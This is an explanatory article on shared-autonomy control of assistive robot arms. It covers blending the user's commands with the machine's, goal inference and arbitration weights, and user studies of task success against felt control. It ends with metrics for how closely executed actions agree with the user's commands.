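# Measuring how much control people keep under shared-autonomy assistance

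## How shared autonomy combines a person's commands with a machine's

In shared autonomy, a person's commands and a machine's own actions jointly determine what a device does. It lies between direct teleoperation, where the device does exactly what the person commands, and full autonomy, where the machine acts without the person. Robot arms on wheelchairs, surgical robots, drones and semi-autonomous cars use some form of it. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the older term, "shared control", to work on space operations at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. The term "shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later with ROTEX, a German robot experiment, and researchers now use the two terms more or less interchangeably. Assistive robots are the largest application, accounting for 49 of the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that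 the survey covers.

For example, a person with limited use of their hands sits in a wheelchair at a table with a mug, a bottle and a bowl on it. They steer a seven-joint robot arm, bolted to the wheelchair, using a three-axis joystick that tilts forward and back, tilts left and right, and twists. They want the mug. The robot's sensors locate all three objects, but nothing on the table shows which one the person wants.

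### Why neither side manages alone

The obvious design is to let the person steer, normally by commanding the hand while software works out the joint angles. Setting the hand's position takes three numbers, setting its orientation takes three more, and opening or closing the gripper takes a seventh. A joystick supplies three at a time, so the controls need at least three modes, such as one for moving the hand, one for turning the wrist and one for the fingers. The person presses buttons to switch between them.

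Switching modes is slow and tiring. In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa interviewed three people who used a Kinova JACO arm at home every day. All three had trouble changing modes, and they often gave up on basic tasks such as eating and relied on a caregiver instead. The researchers then timed six able-bodied people who used a similar arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. They spent about 17.4% of the time changing modes while the arm stood still. The sample was small and included no typical users, but practice doesn't seem to solve the problem, since participants got no significantly faster at switching over half an hour and more than a hundred switches each. *Incrementally Learned Shared Autonomy and Intelligent Mode Switching for Assistive Teleoperation* describes a method, LAMS,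 in which a large language model picks the mode from the context of the task, though the person still has to command every movement.

Full autonomy has a different problem, which is that the machine doesn't know the person's goal. A good planner can work out a reach to any of the three objects, but even with better cameras it can't determine which one the person wants. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created this situation in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a vehicle down at a marked site. They hid the site from a learned assistant. Flying alone, the assistant crashed in 16% of episodes and landed at the right place in under 3%. A simulated pilot that had the location but reacted slowly crashed in 75% and landed at the site in 15%. Together they landed there in 29%, which is still low but nearly twice the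 pilot's rate alone.

A robot can also show the person a menu of goals and carry out the one they choose. Herlant and colleagues note that such systems are easy to operate but often leave their users less satisfied. Users can also choose only from goals that someone included in advance.

### One control cycle

Shared autonomy runs as a loop throughout the task. Each pass starts with the user command, which is the action the person asks for at that moment, before any assistance. For a robot arm, this is usually a velocity for the robot's hand. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), the person tilts a joystick to move the hand of a seven-joint arm forward, back or sideways, and twists it to move the hand up or down.

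From the commands so far, the machine then estimates the goal. The standard method is Bayesian. It needs a list of candidate goals and a model of how likely a person is to give each command if they have a certain goal. Each new command multiplies the probability of every goal by how well that goal explains the command, and the results are rescaled to add up to one:

P(goal | commands) ∝ P(goal) × P(first command | goal) × P(second command | goal) × …

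Suppose the three objects are equally likely to be the person's goal at first, and the person pushes the stick in a direction that has probability 0.8 if they want the mug, 0.4 if they want the bottle and 0.1 if they want the bowl. The probability that they want the mug is then 62%. After a second push with the same probabilities, it is 79% for the mug, 20% for the bottle and 1% for the bowl.

The estimate can be wrong if the list of objects is incomplete or the model of how the person steers is inaccurate. If the person wants the salt and it is not on the list, the system still divides all the probability among the three wrong objects. A model that assumes competent steering will misread someone who consistently steers badly, perhaps because a tremor always pulls the stick to the right. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee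 and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives to explicit probabilities. Neural networks can learn to predict intentions from signals such as gaze or muscle activity, though they do poorly on intentions outside their training data. Other systems interpret behaviour using models of how people think, move or structure a task.

Given a goal, the machine works out its own proposed action. Collier and colleagues use about the simplest rule there is: head in a straight line for the goal at 10 cm per second and slow down near the end. (Their study fixed one goal in advance, so the machine had nothing to infer.)

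Now there are two candidate actions, the user command and the machine's proposal, and the system needs a rule that turns them into one. This is arbitration. The rule can hand control back and forth at set points, or give each side different parts of the job, so that the person positions the hand while the machine turns the wrist. The form that matters most for what follows is the linear blend:

executed action = w × machine's action + (1 − w) × user command

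Here w is the assistance weight, the machine's share. At w = 0 the person teleoperates the machine directly, and at w = 1 the machine is fully autonomous.

Suppose the person pushes straight ahead at 10 cm per second, while the machine steers toward the mug at 6 cm per second ahead and 8 cm per second to the left, which is also 10 overall. With w = 0.25, the hand moves ahead at 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 10 = 9 cm per second and to the left at 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 0 = 2 cm per second. The last column of the table gives the disagreement angle, which is the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the hand moves.

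| Assistance weight | Ahead (cm/s) | Left (cm/s) | Disagreement angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0° |
| 0.25 | 9 | 2 | 13° |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 27° |
| 0.75 | 7 | 6 | 41° |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 53° |

Averaging the two commands can slow the hand. At w = 0.5 it moves at only 8.9 cm per second, although both commands were for 10, and it would have stopped if they had pointed in opposite directions. Collier and colleagues avoid most of this slowing by blending only the direction and taking the speed from the joystick, which also stops the arm when the person lets go. The weight is also a poor guide to how much a command has changed. If the person had pushed straight toward the mug, even w = 0.9 would have changed nothing.

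Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation*, treat w as a function of the situation, and many systems raise it as the machine becomes more confident about the goal. The machine would steer more firmly at 79% for the mug than it did at 62%. Confidence about the goal may not be enough. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded from a user study that arbitration should also depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is. Collier and colleagues give the person a dial that sets w directly.

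The arm then carries out the executed action, and the person sees where the hand went and chooses the next command in response. The assistance in one cycle therefore affects the person's commands in the next. Reddy and colleagues warn that an assistant that keeps ignoring its user's input can make that input worse, because people steer by watching what their own commands do.

### Two other ways to combine them

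A blend usually needs a single predicted goal, so a cautious system that cannot yet pick one gives no help, even when the same action would serve every goal. If all three objects are to the left of the hand, for example, moving left is useful whichever one the person wants. The alternative is to assist towards all plausible goals at once. Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which part of the situation is hidden and the machine has to act on probabilities about it. Here the goal is hidden, and the user's commands are evidence about it. Solving such a problem exactly is rarely practical. A common approximation scores each action separately for each goal, as if that goal were certain, then averages the scores using the current probabilities and picks the action with the best average. This approach still needs a list of goals and a model of the user.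 In its plainest version, it also uses the command only as evidence, so the executed action need not resemble what the person asked for unless the designer adds a penalty for departing from it.

A learned copilot can work without a list of goals or a model of the pilot. Reddy and colleagues call the person (or a program standing in for one) the pilot and the learned assistant the copilot. Their copilot is a neural network that receives the pilot's command alongside its sensor readings and estimates how well each available action would turn out. The system then executes the action closest to the command among those the network rates as good enough. The training reward combines a programmed part for things any pilot would want, such as not tipping over, with feedback on whether the task succeeded. The network isn't told that goals exist, so it has to learn how a command such as a push to the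 left relates to where the pilot wants to land. In simulation, when a list of goals and a roughly correct model of the pilot were available, a copilot that used them did better than one that worked from raw commands.

### The letter alpha

Papers on blending usually write the assistance weight as alpha. For Collier and colleagues and Farhadi and colleagues, alpha = 1 means that the machine has full control. Reddy and colleagues also have an alpha between 0 and 1, but theirs is the pilot tolerance: how poor a command may be and still be executed. At 0 the copilot permits only the action it rates best, and at 1 it permits any command at all. So alpha = 1 means full control for the person. (Confusingly, they also describe it as "the amount of assistance", though a higher value gives less.)

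Readers can easily get a result backwards this way. When Reddy and colleagues had people fly a real drone, they set alpha to 1 while the pilot was pressing a key and to 0 otherwise. The pilot had complete control while pressing keys, but a reader used to the blending papers would conclude that the pilot had none. Subtracting from 1 does not convert a tolerance into a blending weight, because a weight of 0.4 pulls every command some way towards the machine's proposal, whereas a tolerance of 0.6 leaves a good command unchanged and replaces a bad one.

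### What evaluations usually report

The most common evaluation tool in the papers that Hagenow and colleagues surveyed is a questionnaire about workload. Success rate, completion time, effort and tracking error are also common, next to many measures that researchers invented for a single task. For the arm at the table, the usual ones come to this:

- Success rate is the share of trials in which the person completes the task, by a rule set in advance. In one of their experiments Collier and colleagues counted a grasp as successful if the object was inside the gripper after it first closed.
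- Completion time runs from the start of a trial to the end of the task. It depends on what the researchers do with failed trials, which they may leave out or count at the time limit.
- Path length is the total distance the hand travels. A shorter path counts as better, on the assumption that detours are mistakes. Where the task prescribes a path, researchers report tracking error instead, the distance between that path and the actual one.
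- Joystick input is how much steering the person did, for instance the time the stick was off centre, the summed size of the commands or the number of mode switches. Papers often treat it as a measure of effort.
- The workload questionnaire is usually the NASA Task Load Index, which asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did.

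These numbers tend to come from small samples. Hagenow and colleagues found that 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, and the median was ten among studies with more than two.

Joystick input is the measure closest to control, but it is ambiguous. In the study by Reddy and colleagues, drone pilots turned the camera towards their target and then left the copilot to fly to the landing pad. Their input dropped because they had already shown what they wanted. It would drop in much the same way if a pilot had given up trying to influence the copilot.

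To find out how much control the person at the table kept, one would have to ask whether the hand went where they pushed and how often the assistant executed something other than their command. One would also have to ask whether they would have got the bottle if they had steered for it, and whether they felt that they were moving the arm. The answers can differ for the same trial, because an assistant that follows nearly every command may still step in at the one moment that decides between the mug and the bottle.

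## Why task success does not show which assistance is better

A designer might reply that none of these questions matters as long as the person gets the mug. On that view, the best assistant is the one with the highest success rate or, among assistants that succeed equally often, the fastest. The argument against it has three premises:

1. Assistance is good so far as it serves what the person wants.
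2. Nobody can observe directly what the person wants. Researchers score success against a goal that they assigned, or that they asked the person to name.
3. People sometimes care about how they reach a result, and about who does the work, as well as about the result itself.

If all three are true, a ranking of assistants by success can differ from a ranking by what people want.

The first premise would need a qualification for a car, where other people's safety also matters, but it is hard to dispute for an arm on somebody's own wheelchair. The second describes how experiments work. A participant told to "fetch the mug" may not want a mug, in which case the trial tests how well the assistant helps with an instruction. Asking people to name a goal is better, but their answer leaves a lot out. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for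 Teleoperation and Teaming* that many goals, such as where to set an object down or how large a bite to cut, lie on a continuum, and people can't specify them precisely. People also change their minds. If someone decides halfway through that they want the bottle instead of the mug, and the arm brings the mug anyway, the trial still counts as a success.

How much the third premise matters depends on how much people care about steering the arm themselves. Suppose getting the mug is worth 1 to someone, and steering is worth a further c, whether or not they succeed. Assistant A takes over and succeeds 95% of the time. Assistant B leaves the steering to the person and succeeds 85% of the time. A is then worth 0.95 and B is worth 0.85 + c, so B is better whenever c is above 0.1. Ranking by success rate puts A first whatever c is. That ranking is right for someone who doesn't mind who steers. For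 someone who finds steering a chore, c is negative, and A's advantage is larger than the difference in success rates.

### Control as insurance against a wrong guess

People also have a reason to keep control that doesn't depend on the third premise. Someone who cares only about getting the mug still has reason to want the joystick if the machine might reach for the bottle instead.

After two pushes of the stick, the machine in the earlier example gives the mug a 79% probability of being the object the person wants. If it is right in 79% of such cases, takes over at that point and never fumbles a grasp, the person gets the object they want 79% of the time. A second machine lets the person keep steering. Suppose their steering spoils one grasp in ten when the machine's guess is right, but redirects the hand in time in two out of three cases when the guess is wrong. They then get what they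 want in 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 2/3 = 85% of cases. If the rates of spoiled grasps and successful corrections stay the same, the second machine does better until the guesses are right about 87% of the time.

An experiment will miss the benefit of letting a person correct the machine's wrong guesses if the machine knows the goal from the start, as it did for Collier and colleagues. The machine that takes over then scores 100% and the steerable one scores 90%, so the experiment measures how much steering lowers success but never includes a case where steering prevents a failure. Researchers could measure success better by letting the machine guess wrongly as often as it would in real use. The benefit also shrinks as machines get better at inferring goals. A better success measure would not capture c, the value a person places on doing the steering, and c does not shrink as machines improve.

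### Grasping objects: faster help, less felt control

Experiments can test whether people care about more than the result. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) had ten people use a real robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. All ten had experience in robotics, but none had used this system. One joystick moved the hand horizontally, another moved it up and down, and a button closed the fingers. After practicing, each person picked up every object once with each of two kinds of assistance, in a random order.

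One kind of assistance was a blend based on Dragan and Srinivasa's method. It grew stronger as the hand approached the nearest suitable grasp and was zero beyond a set distance, so the person began each trial steering alone. The other kind helped towards all the objects at once. It added the robot's own movement to the user's command from the start, and the hand kept moving even when the person gave no input.

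People finished faster with the all-goals assistance (p = 0.006, meaning that a difference this large would turn up by chance about six times in a thousand if the two kinds were equally fast). They also moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). But they felt more in control with blending (p = 0.007 in Javdani and colleagues' later, fuller report). Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for all-goals assistance, where 4 is neutral. When rating whether they would like to use each system, they gave blending 4.9 out of 7 and all-goals assistance 4.1. Neither the preference nor the difference between these ratings was statistically significant.

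With ten people and six trials each, the study could easily have missed a real preference in either direction, so the lean towards blending is weak evidence by itself. The result about speed and control is firmer. Participants recognised that they were faster with the all-goals assistance but still felt less in control. One said that they got faster after some practice but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". The gap between the two systems was smaller when participants were asked whether the robot did what they wanted. For some people, then, the arm apparently moved as they wanted without making them feel in control.

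The recordings show that people used the same assistance in different ways. Some of those who preferred the all-goals assistance let the arm do most of the moving and pushed just enough to direct it to the right object. One of them gave no input in one of the three directions of movement in any of these trials, because the arm always moved correctly in that direction by itself. People who preferred blending often pushed against the all-goals assistance. In one such case the person still finished sooner than with blending, so the conflict could not be detected from completion time.

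### Spearing food: a harder task and four methods

Javdani and colleagues followed this with a harder task. They recruited 23 able-bodied people from the local community, aged 19 to 59, and analysed the results of 22, excluding one who had not understood the instructions. Each person used a Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm, to line up a fork above one of three bites of food on a plate. The arm then speared the bite and served it automatically. The joystick had two axes, so people needed three control modes to steer the fork.

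Participants made five attempts with each of four methods: direct teleoperation, blending, all-goals assistance and full autonomy. They knew the methods only by number. The table shows which method in each pair did better when the difference was statistically significant. All the differences in speed had p-values of 0.001 or less.

| Pair | More successful | Faster | Felt more in control | Liked more | Ranked higher |
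|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy and all-goals | – | Full autonomy | All-goals (p < 0.001) | – | – |
| Full autonomy and blending | – | Full autonomy | Blending (p = 0.001) | – | – |
| Full autonomy and direct | – | Full autonomy | Direct (p < 0.001) | – | – |
| All-goals and blending | All-goals (p = 0.050) | All-goals | Blending (p < 0.001) | All-goals (p = 0.012) | All-goals (p = 0.006) |
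| All-goals and direct | All-goals (p = 0.021) | All-goals | Direct (p = 0.008) | – | – |
| Blending and direct | – | – | Direct (p = 0.002) | – | – |

People also rated the all-goals assistance as quicker than blending (p = 0.010) and direct teleoperation (p = 0.043). Their answers about whether the robot did what they wanted and whether it perceived their goals accurately did not differ significantly between methods.

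People felt less in control with each increase in assistance, but their preferences followed neither felt control nor performance. They preferred all-goals assistance to blending although they felt less in control of it, and ranking the two by success would have given the same order. Full autonomy fits this pattern less well. It was significantly faster than every other method and took the least effort, yet people did not rank it significantly above any of them. On average they ranked it below direct teleoperation, which was slower and less successful, although 22 people were too few to establish that difference in preference.

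Full autonomy also shows how the second premise can go wrong. With the other three methods, the researchers asked people to say aloud which bite they wanted and counted a trial as successful if they got it. With full autonomy, the robot chose the bite, so success can only have meant that it speared something. Many participants complained about the lack of choice, and one wrote that although autonomy was the fastest and easiest method, "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". A trial could count as a success even if that person didn't get the food they wanted.

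Part of the benefit of keeping control was being able to correct the robot's mistakes. All-goals assistance had a slightly higher average success rate than full autonomy, though not significantly so, and Javdani and colleagues attribute this to people correcting small errors in where the robot thought the food was. The assistance made these corrections difficult because the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to move it away. Only some participants succeeded.

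Blending did badly because its help came too late, which a measure of overall control would also miss. The system could not confidently predict the goal 69% of the time, and it took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to help at all. By then people had already done the hard part, turning the fork to point down. One said that the robot did eventually line up the arm, but "most of the hard work was done by me". The timing of the help seems to have mattered more than the amount.

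### People give up control when the task is hard

People leaned towards the method that left them more control on the easy task, and preferred the one that left them less on the hard task. Two earlier studies found similar preferences. Dragan and Srinivasa found, as Javdani and colleagues summarise it, that people wanted more help when a task was difficult, even though they had less control. You and Hauser reported a similar result for people steering a robot arm with a two-dimensional input. If people give up control whenever that gets the task done, success might be a good enough guide to which assistance is better, at least for the difficult tasks where assistance is most useful.

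This objection has some force, since nobody needs a control measure to choose between an assistant that makes a nearly impossible task possible and one that doesn't. But Wang, Sifferman and Gleicher (2023), in *Exploiting Task Tolerances in Mimicry-based Telemanipulation*, report a condition on You and Hauser's result: people tolerated a loss of control only in return for a significant improvement in performance. They would not need that improvement if control were worth nothing to them. In the earlier example, c would be positive but smaller than the value of good help on a hard task. c would then determine the choice whenever two assistants perform about equally well, which is common when researchers compare one good system with another.

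The contrast between the grasping and feeding studies is also weaker evidence about task difficulty than it looks. The studies used different arms, joysticks and participants (roboticists in one, members of the public in the other), and no one in either study did both the easy task and the hard one.

### People with spinal cord injuries

None of the people in the feeding study needed a robot to eat. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues worked with ten people who had spinal cord injuries, most of whom could not pick up any of the six test objects unaided. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, and both groups operated a real robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. The manual group controlled the gripper's position and orientation themselves, while the automatic group clicked on an object in a camera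 image and the arm went to grasp it. At the end, everyone completed a questionnaire that rated how the device affected their competence, adaptability and self-esteem, from −3 to +3.

*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports that by then the two groups took about equally long to complete the tasks. The automatic group needed significantly less effort but was not correspondingly more satisfied. So a ranking by effort would have favoured the automatic mode more clearly than its users did.

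Javdani and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people often prefer more control, but it supports a weaker claim. Each participant used only one mode, so nobody compared the two, and nobody gave up speed for control because completion times were about equal. The change over the three weeks may be just as important. The manual group got much faster and needed fewer commands with practice, so a test lasting only the first week might well have given a different ranking.

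Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let people set the assistance themselves. Their 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, used a real robotic arm to reach for objects to grasp and bowls to scoop from. The system blended each person's commands with the machine's, giving the machine's more weight as its confidence about the goal rose. Participants first tried direct teleoperation and three fixed levels of assistance, including the maximum. They then asked for "more" or "a little less" until they were satisfied, while an operator adjusted three settings: how confident the machine had to be before it helped, how confident it had to be to help fully, and how large the assistance weight could get. The researchers deliberately did not define what participants were trying to optimise, since their choices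 would reveal it.

Each person did this for two tasks, which made 34 rounds. In 7 rounds the person was at least one standard error slower with their chosen setting than with maximum assistance, and in 14 rounds they switched modes more often. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that people were not always optimising for time or effort, because they had already tried a setting that did better on both. Those counts are weak evidence. With only three trials per setting, even if the two settings were equally fast, chance alone would make the chosen one slower by that much in roughly one round in six, or five or six of the 34. The count of mode switches didn't require any minimum difference.

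The changes people made between the first task and the second are more convincing. Uninjured participants reduced the assistance (p = 0.006), although their performance got worse. The four participants with spinal cord injuries increased it (p = 0.020), and their performance improved. Four people are too few to represent everyone with such an injury, but the result is a reason for caution about the many studies that test assistive robots on healthy volunteers. Volunteers who find steering easy may value doing it themselves more than the people who would live with the device do.

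People with impairments don't always prefer more help, either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have studied robots that feed people, including the preferences of users with mobility impairments. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as showing that people don't want a fully autonomous feeding robot, because they want to be in control at different points of its movement. A single overall setting for the amount of autonomy could not satisfy that preference.

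### Imagining a robot in the house

Yang and colleagues surveyed 21 people recruited through an American university, 18 of them women and all between 18 and 34. Participants did not operate a robot but read descriptions of four versions of the same household robot. The first acted on its own, the second learned from the user's demonstrations and then acted on its own, a hired professional controlled the third remotely, and the user controlled the fourth remotely. Participants rated the sense of agency they would expect with each, meaning how far they would feel in control of the robot's actions and their results.

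A statistical model of the answers estimated a score of 3.4 on a five-point scale for the robot that users steered themselves, 2.5 for the robot they taught, and 1.5 for the fully autonomous robot. The robot controlled by a professional they didn't know scored about 1.4, slightly below the autonomous one, or 2.6 for someone who trusted the professional. If people cared only about the result, it should have made little difference to them whether the manufacturer, a hired operator or they themselves decided how the robot behaved.

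Participants then ranked the robots for particular jobs. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the two robots that acted on their own. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, they most often ranked the robot they would steer themselves first. For bringing medication or making a snack for a child with allergies, an overwhelming majority ranked that robot first, and the fully autonomous robot came last.

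Much of this desire for control could be a desire for insurance against mistakes. If a mistake could put a child in hospital, it makes sense to want to be able to stop it, even if you don't enjoy steering a robot through the kitchen. One participant wanted full control over such tasks "to ensure it does it right". The answers about the board game are harder to explain that way. Some people wanted a human in control, even if it was someone else, because they thought the mother would feel less lonely. Another participant wanted the robot that best represented them, and preferred one they had taught to one that might play better.

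The survey probably makes manual control look more attractive than it would be in use, because participants only imagined steering. They did not spend the time and effort it can take, such as switching modes thirty times to get a pill bottle off a shelf. Some did consider the difficulty, and gave the robot they would steer a lower rank because they doubted that they could control it well. The survey also did not include shared autonomy, so it gives evidence that people care who decides but doesn't show how they would rate sharing control with the robot.

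### Control is a proxy too

One could accept all of this and still object to measuring control because control, like success, is not what people want. Someone who only wants a drink gains nothing from an arm that follows every command but never reaches the mug. People who taught a robot might also feel that they had decided what it did, even though any measure of their moment-to-moment input would be zero.

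The study by Wang and colleagues is good evidence for this objection. Their 20 participants moved a hand-held controller, and a real robot arm copied the movement. In one condition the arm tried to match the hand's position and rotation exactly. In the other it could depart from them where the task allowed, for example by tilting a pen while keeping the tip on the line. People literally had less control in the second condition, but on average they rated their feeling of control higher (5.52 against 4.08, p < 0.001), and 18 of the 20 said in interviews that they preferred it. They also performed better with it at writing and erasing, with no significant difference on three other tasks.

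The reason seems to be that the arm couldn't copy the person's commands exactly. When it tried to match everything, the pen tip ended up an average of 9.1 cm from where the person had directed it, compared with 0.6 cm when the arm was free to tilt the pen. Giving up on matching the tilt, which people didn't care about, let the arm follow them much more closely in the position of the tip, which they did care about. A measure that counts every departure from the user's command equally would have given the wrong result here.

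This is a good reason not to maximise control, and to be careful about which departures a measure counts. But success rate still isn't enough on its own, because it is the same whether the person directed the arm to the mug or the arm went there regardless. A measure of control would show that difference, but not whether the person got a drink.

### Why not just ask people which system they prefer?

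Researchers should ask people which system they prefer, and most of the evidence in this section comes from studies that did. A person's preference reflects speed, effort, control and anything else that matters to them, without anyone having to decide how to weigh these factors. If many people had used two systems at home for months and clearly preferred one, it would be odd to overrule them because of a success rate or a measure of control.

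Researchers rarely have that kind of evidence. After six trials with ten people, Javdani and colleagues could tell which system was faster but not which one participants preferred. Preferences can also change with practice. One participant disliked the all-goals assistance at first, came to prefer it slightly, and thought more experience might strengthen that preference.

People also judge a machine's failures differently from their own. In the feeding study, eight people had a failed trial under full autonomy, and five of them commented on the algorithm's failure. Nineteen had at least one failure under direct teleoperation, but only two commented on their own performance, while others blamed the system, the joystick or their view of the plate. Javdani and colleagues suggest that people penalise autonomy for its shortcomings more than they penalise their own control. A low ranking for an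 autonomous system could therefore reflect a dislike of being overruled or just a readiness to blame the robot.

A ranking also gives a designer little idea what to change. Blending came last on average in the feeding study, but the ranking alone would not have shown that the help arrived after the difficult part was over. Researchers learned this from people's comments and from recordings of how much the system assisted at each stage. The assistance in these experiments could update 50 times a second, which is too often for anyone to rate each update. To find when the arm stopped following the person, researchers have to compare the person's commands with the arm's movements.

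## Agreement between the user's command and the executed action

Command agreement is how close the user command is to the executed action. Measuring it requires recording both at every update. There are several formulas, and the choice depends first on whether the person presses buttons or moves a stick.

### Formulas for buttons and joysticks

Buttons give discrete commands, and the simplest measure for those is the exact match rate:

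exact match rate = updates at which the executed action equals the user command ÷ all updates

If the assistant executes the command unchanged at 450 of 500 updates, the rate is 90%. The rate ignores the size of a change. Suppose a player flies a lander with a side thruster (left, off or right) and a main engine (on or off), and asks for left thrust with the engine on. If the assistant only switches the engine off, that is one mismatch. If it also fires the thruster to the right, that is still one mismatch. Counting the dimensions that match separates the two cases:

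matching dimensions = number of components in which the executed action equals the user command

Here the count is one out of two in the first case and zero in the second. But this count treats a change from left to off the same as a change from left to right, and it weights the thruster and the engine equally even when only the engine is keeping the lander from crashing.

Both measures can also be high by chance. If a pilot and a machine each fire an engine 20% of the time, independently of each other, both fire 4% of the time and neither fires 64% of the time. They therefore match 68% of the time by chance, so a match rate of 70% would be very little evidence that the machine was responding to the pilot's commands.

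Joysticks give continuous commands, for which the match rate is close to useless. Even an assistance weight of 0.01 changes the numbers slightly at almost every update, so the rate would be near zero. Euclidean distance measures how large the change is:

distance = √[(executed₁ − user₁)² + (executed₂ − user₂)² + …]

For velocities, the distance is in centimetres per second. It reflects changes in both speed and direction, but doesn't show which one changed. If the person commands 10 cm per second, a distance of 5 cm per second could mean that the hand moved in the commanded direction at half speed, or that it moved at full speed but 29° off.

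Cosine similarity compares only the directions:

cosine similarity = (executed · user) ÷ (|executed| × |user|)

The dot in the numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds the products. The similarity is 1 if the hand moves exactly as commanded, 0 if it moves at right angles to the command and −1 if it moves the opposite way. High values can mislead, because a hand moving 20° off the commanded direction still scores 0.94, although after 30 cm it is about 10 cm to one side of where the person was steering.

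Collier and colleagues express the same comparison as an angle, the disagreement angle:

disagreement angle = arctan2(|executed × user|, executed · user)

The cross denotes the cross product, whose length is the product of the two speeds and the sine of the angle between the directions. The dot product is the product of the same speeds and the cosine of that angle. The function arctan2 uses these two numbers to calculate the angle, between 0° and 180°, and the speeds cancel out. The cross product needs vectors with three components, so for vectors with more or fewer, researchers can take the arccosine of the cosine similarity instead.

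The angle does not depend on speed, so it misses some large changes. Suppose the person pushes right at 10 cm per second while the machine proposes left at 10. With an assistance weight of 0.45, the arm moves right at 1 cm per second and the angle is 0°, which is perfect agreement. With a weight of 0.55, it moves left at the same speed and the angle is 180°. The main effect on the person is the same in both cases: the arm nearly stops. Reporting the executed speed as a share of the commanded speed (here 10%) alongside the angle would show this.

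Rotation causes a more basic problem, because combining it with position in one vector makes the angle between command and action depend on the unit of distance. Suppose the person asks the hand to move ahead at 10 cm per second while the wrist turns at 0.5 radians per second, and the robot moves ahead as asked but turns the wrist the wrong way at the same speed. The angle between the two vectors is 6° if distance is recorded in centimetres and 157° if it is recorded in metres. Position and rotation therefore need separate scores. Wang and colleagues, whose participants commanded the hand's pose rather than its velocity, reported the position error as a distance and the rotation error as an angle. They left out dimensions that didn't matter to the task, such as the rotation of a round eraser about its own axis.

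### Full autonomy can score well

The middle columns of the table show how a linear blend changes the command when the person commands right and the machine proposes up, both at 10 cm per second. The last two columns show the same calculation for a machine proposal only 20° from the command.

| Assistance weight | Angle, proposal 90° off | Distance (cm/s) | Angle, proposal 20° off | Distance (cm/s) |
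|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18° | 3.5 | 5° | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 45° | 7.1 | 10° | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 72° | 10.6 | 15° | 2.6 |
| 1 | 90° | 14.1 | 20° | 3.5 |

Under full autonomy the user's command has no effect on the arm, yet the angle between the command and the executed action is only 20° if the machine happens to move in nearly the same direction. The angle is 18° when the user keeps three quarters of the authority but the machine steers in a very different direction. The distance between command and action is 3.5 in both cases.

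The reason is visible in the blending formula from earlier, once the user command is subtracted from both sides:

executed action − user command = w × (machine's action − user command)

The distance is thus the machine's authority (w) multiplied by how far its proposal is from what the person asked for. The angle also depends on both quantities, but not as a simple product. A low score can mean that the machine deferred to the person or that it happened to agree with them. The difference matters when the person changes their mind, because a machine that only agreed with them may not follow the new command.

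The disagreement angle partly reflects the participant's skill. When the machine heads straight for a known goal, as it did in Collier and colleagues' study, a participant who steers well will have a small angle even at w = 1, while one who steers badly will have a large one. The same assistant would therefore appear to leave people more control when tested on experts than when tested on beginners.

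In a plain linear blend, the distance between the user's command and the executed action depends on both the weight w given to the assistant's proposal and the gap between that proposal and the command. Recording the proposal as well makes it possible to report both, since w equals the distance divided by the gap. Other arbitration rules have no single w, but the gap is still worth reporting because it shows how often the proposal and the command differed, and agreement is only informative about control when they did.

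### Two comparisons that papers run together

Many shared-autonomy systems already calculate the similarity between the user command and the machine's proposal, for a different purpose. They use it to guess the goal. Jain and Argall (2019), in *Probabilistic Human Intent Recognition for Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, formulate this kind of inference mathematically. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use cosine similarity for it. For every candidate goal, their system works out the action that would serve the goal and compares it with the joystick input:

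P(command | goal) ∝ exp[β × (cosine similarity + 1)]

The constant β sets how quickly the estimate changes. If β = 1 and the person wants the mug, a command that points exactly along the proposal for the mug is 2.7 times as likely as one at right angles to it. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) similarly uses a dot product between command and proposal, which it calls "agreement", and adds it to a term for how close the hand is to each object.

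Agreement between the person and the machine doesn't show whether the arm followed the person. In Fu and colleagues' system, the assistance weight is 0 until the machine gives one goal a probability above 0.8, and 0.1 after that. If the command and the machine's proposal have the same speed, a weight of 0.1 cannot turn the hand more than 6.4° away from the command. So the person and the machine could disagree completely about where to go while the executed action stayed very close to the command.

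The two comparisons can even move in opposite directions by design. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a robot that runs a learned policy while a person steps in to correct it. The arbitration rule gives the person more control the further their action diverges from the policy's, so low agreement with the proposal produces high agreement with the executed action. (It also gives more control for a larger input, using a separate term because cosine similarity ignores size.)

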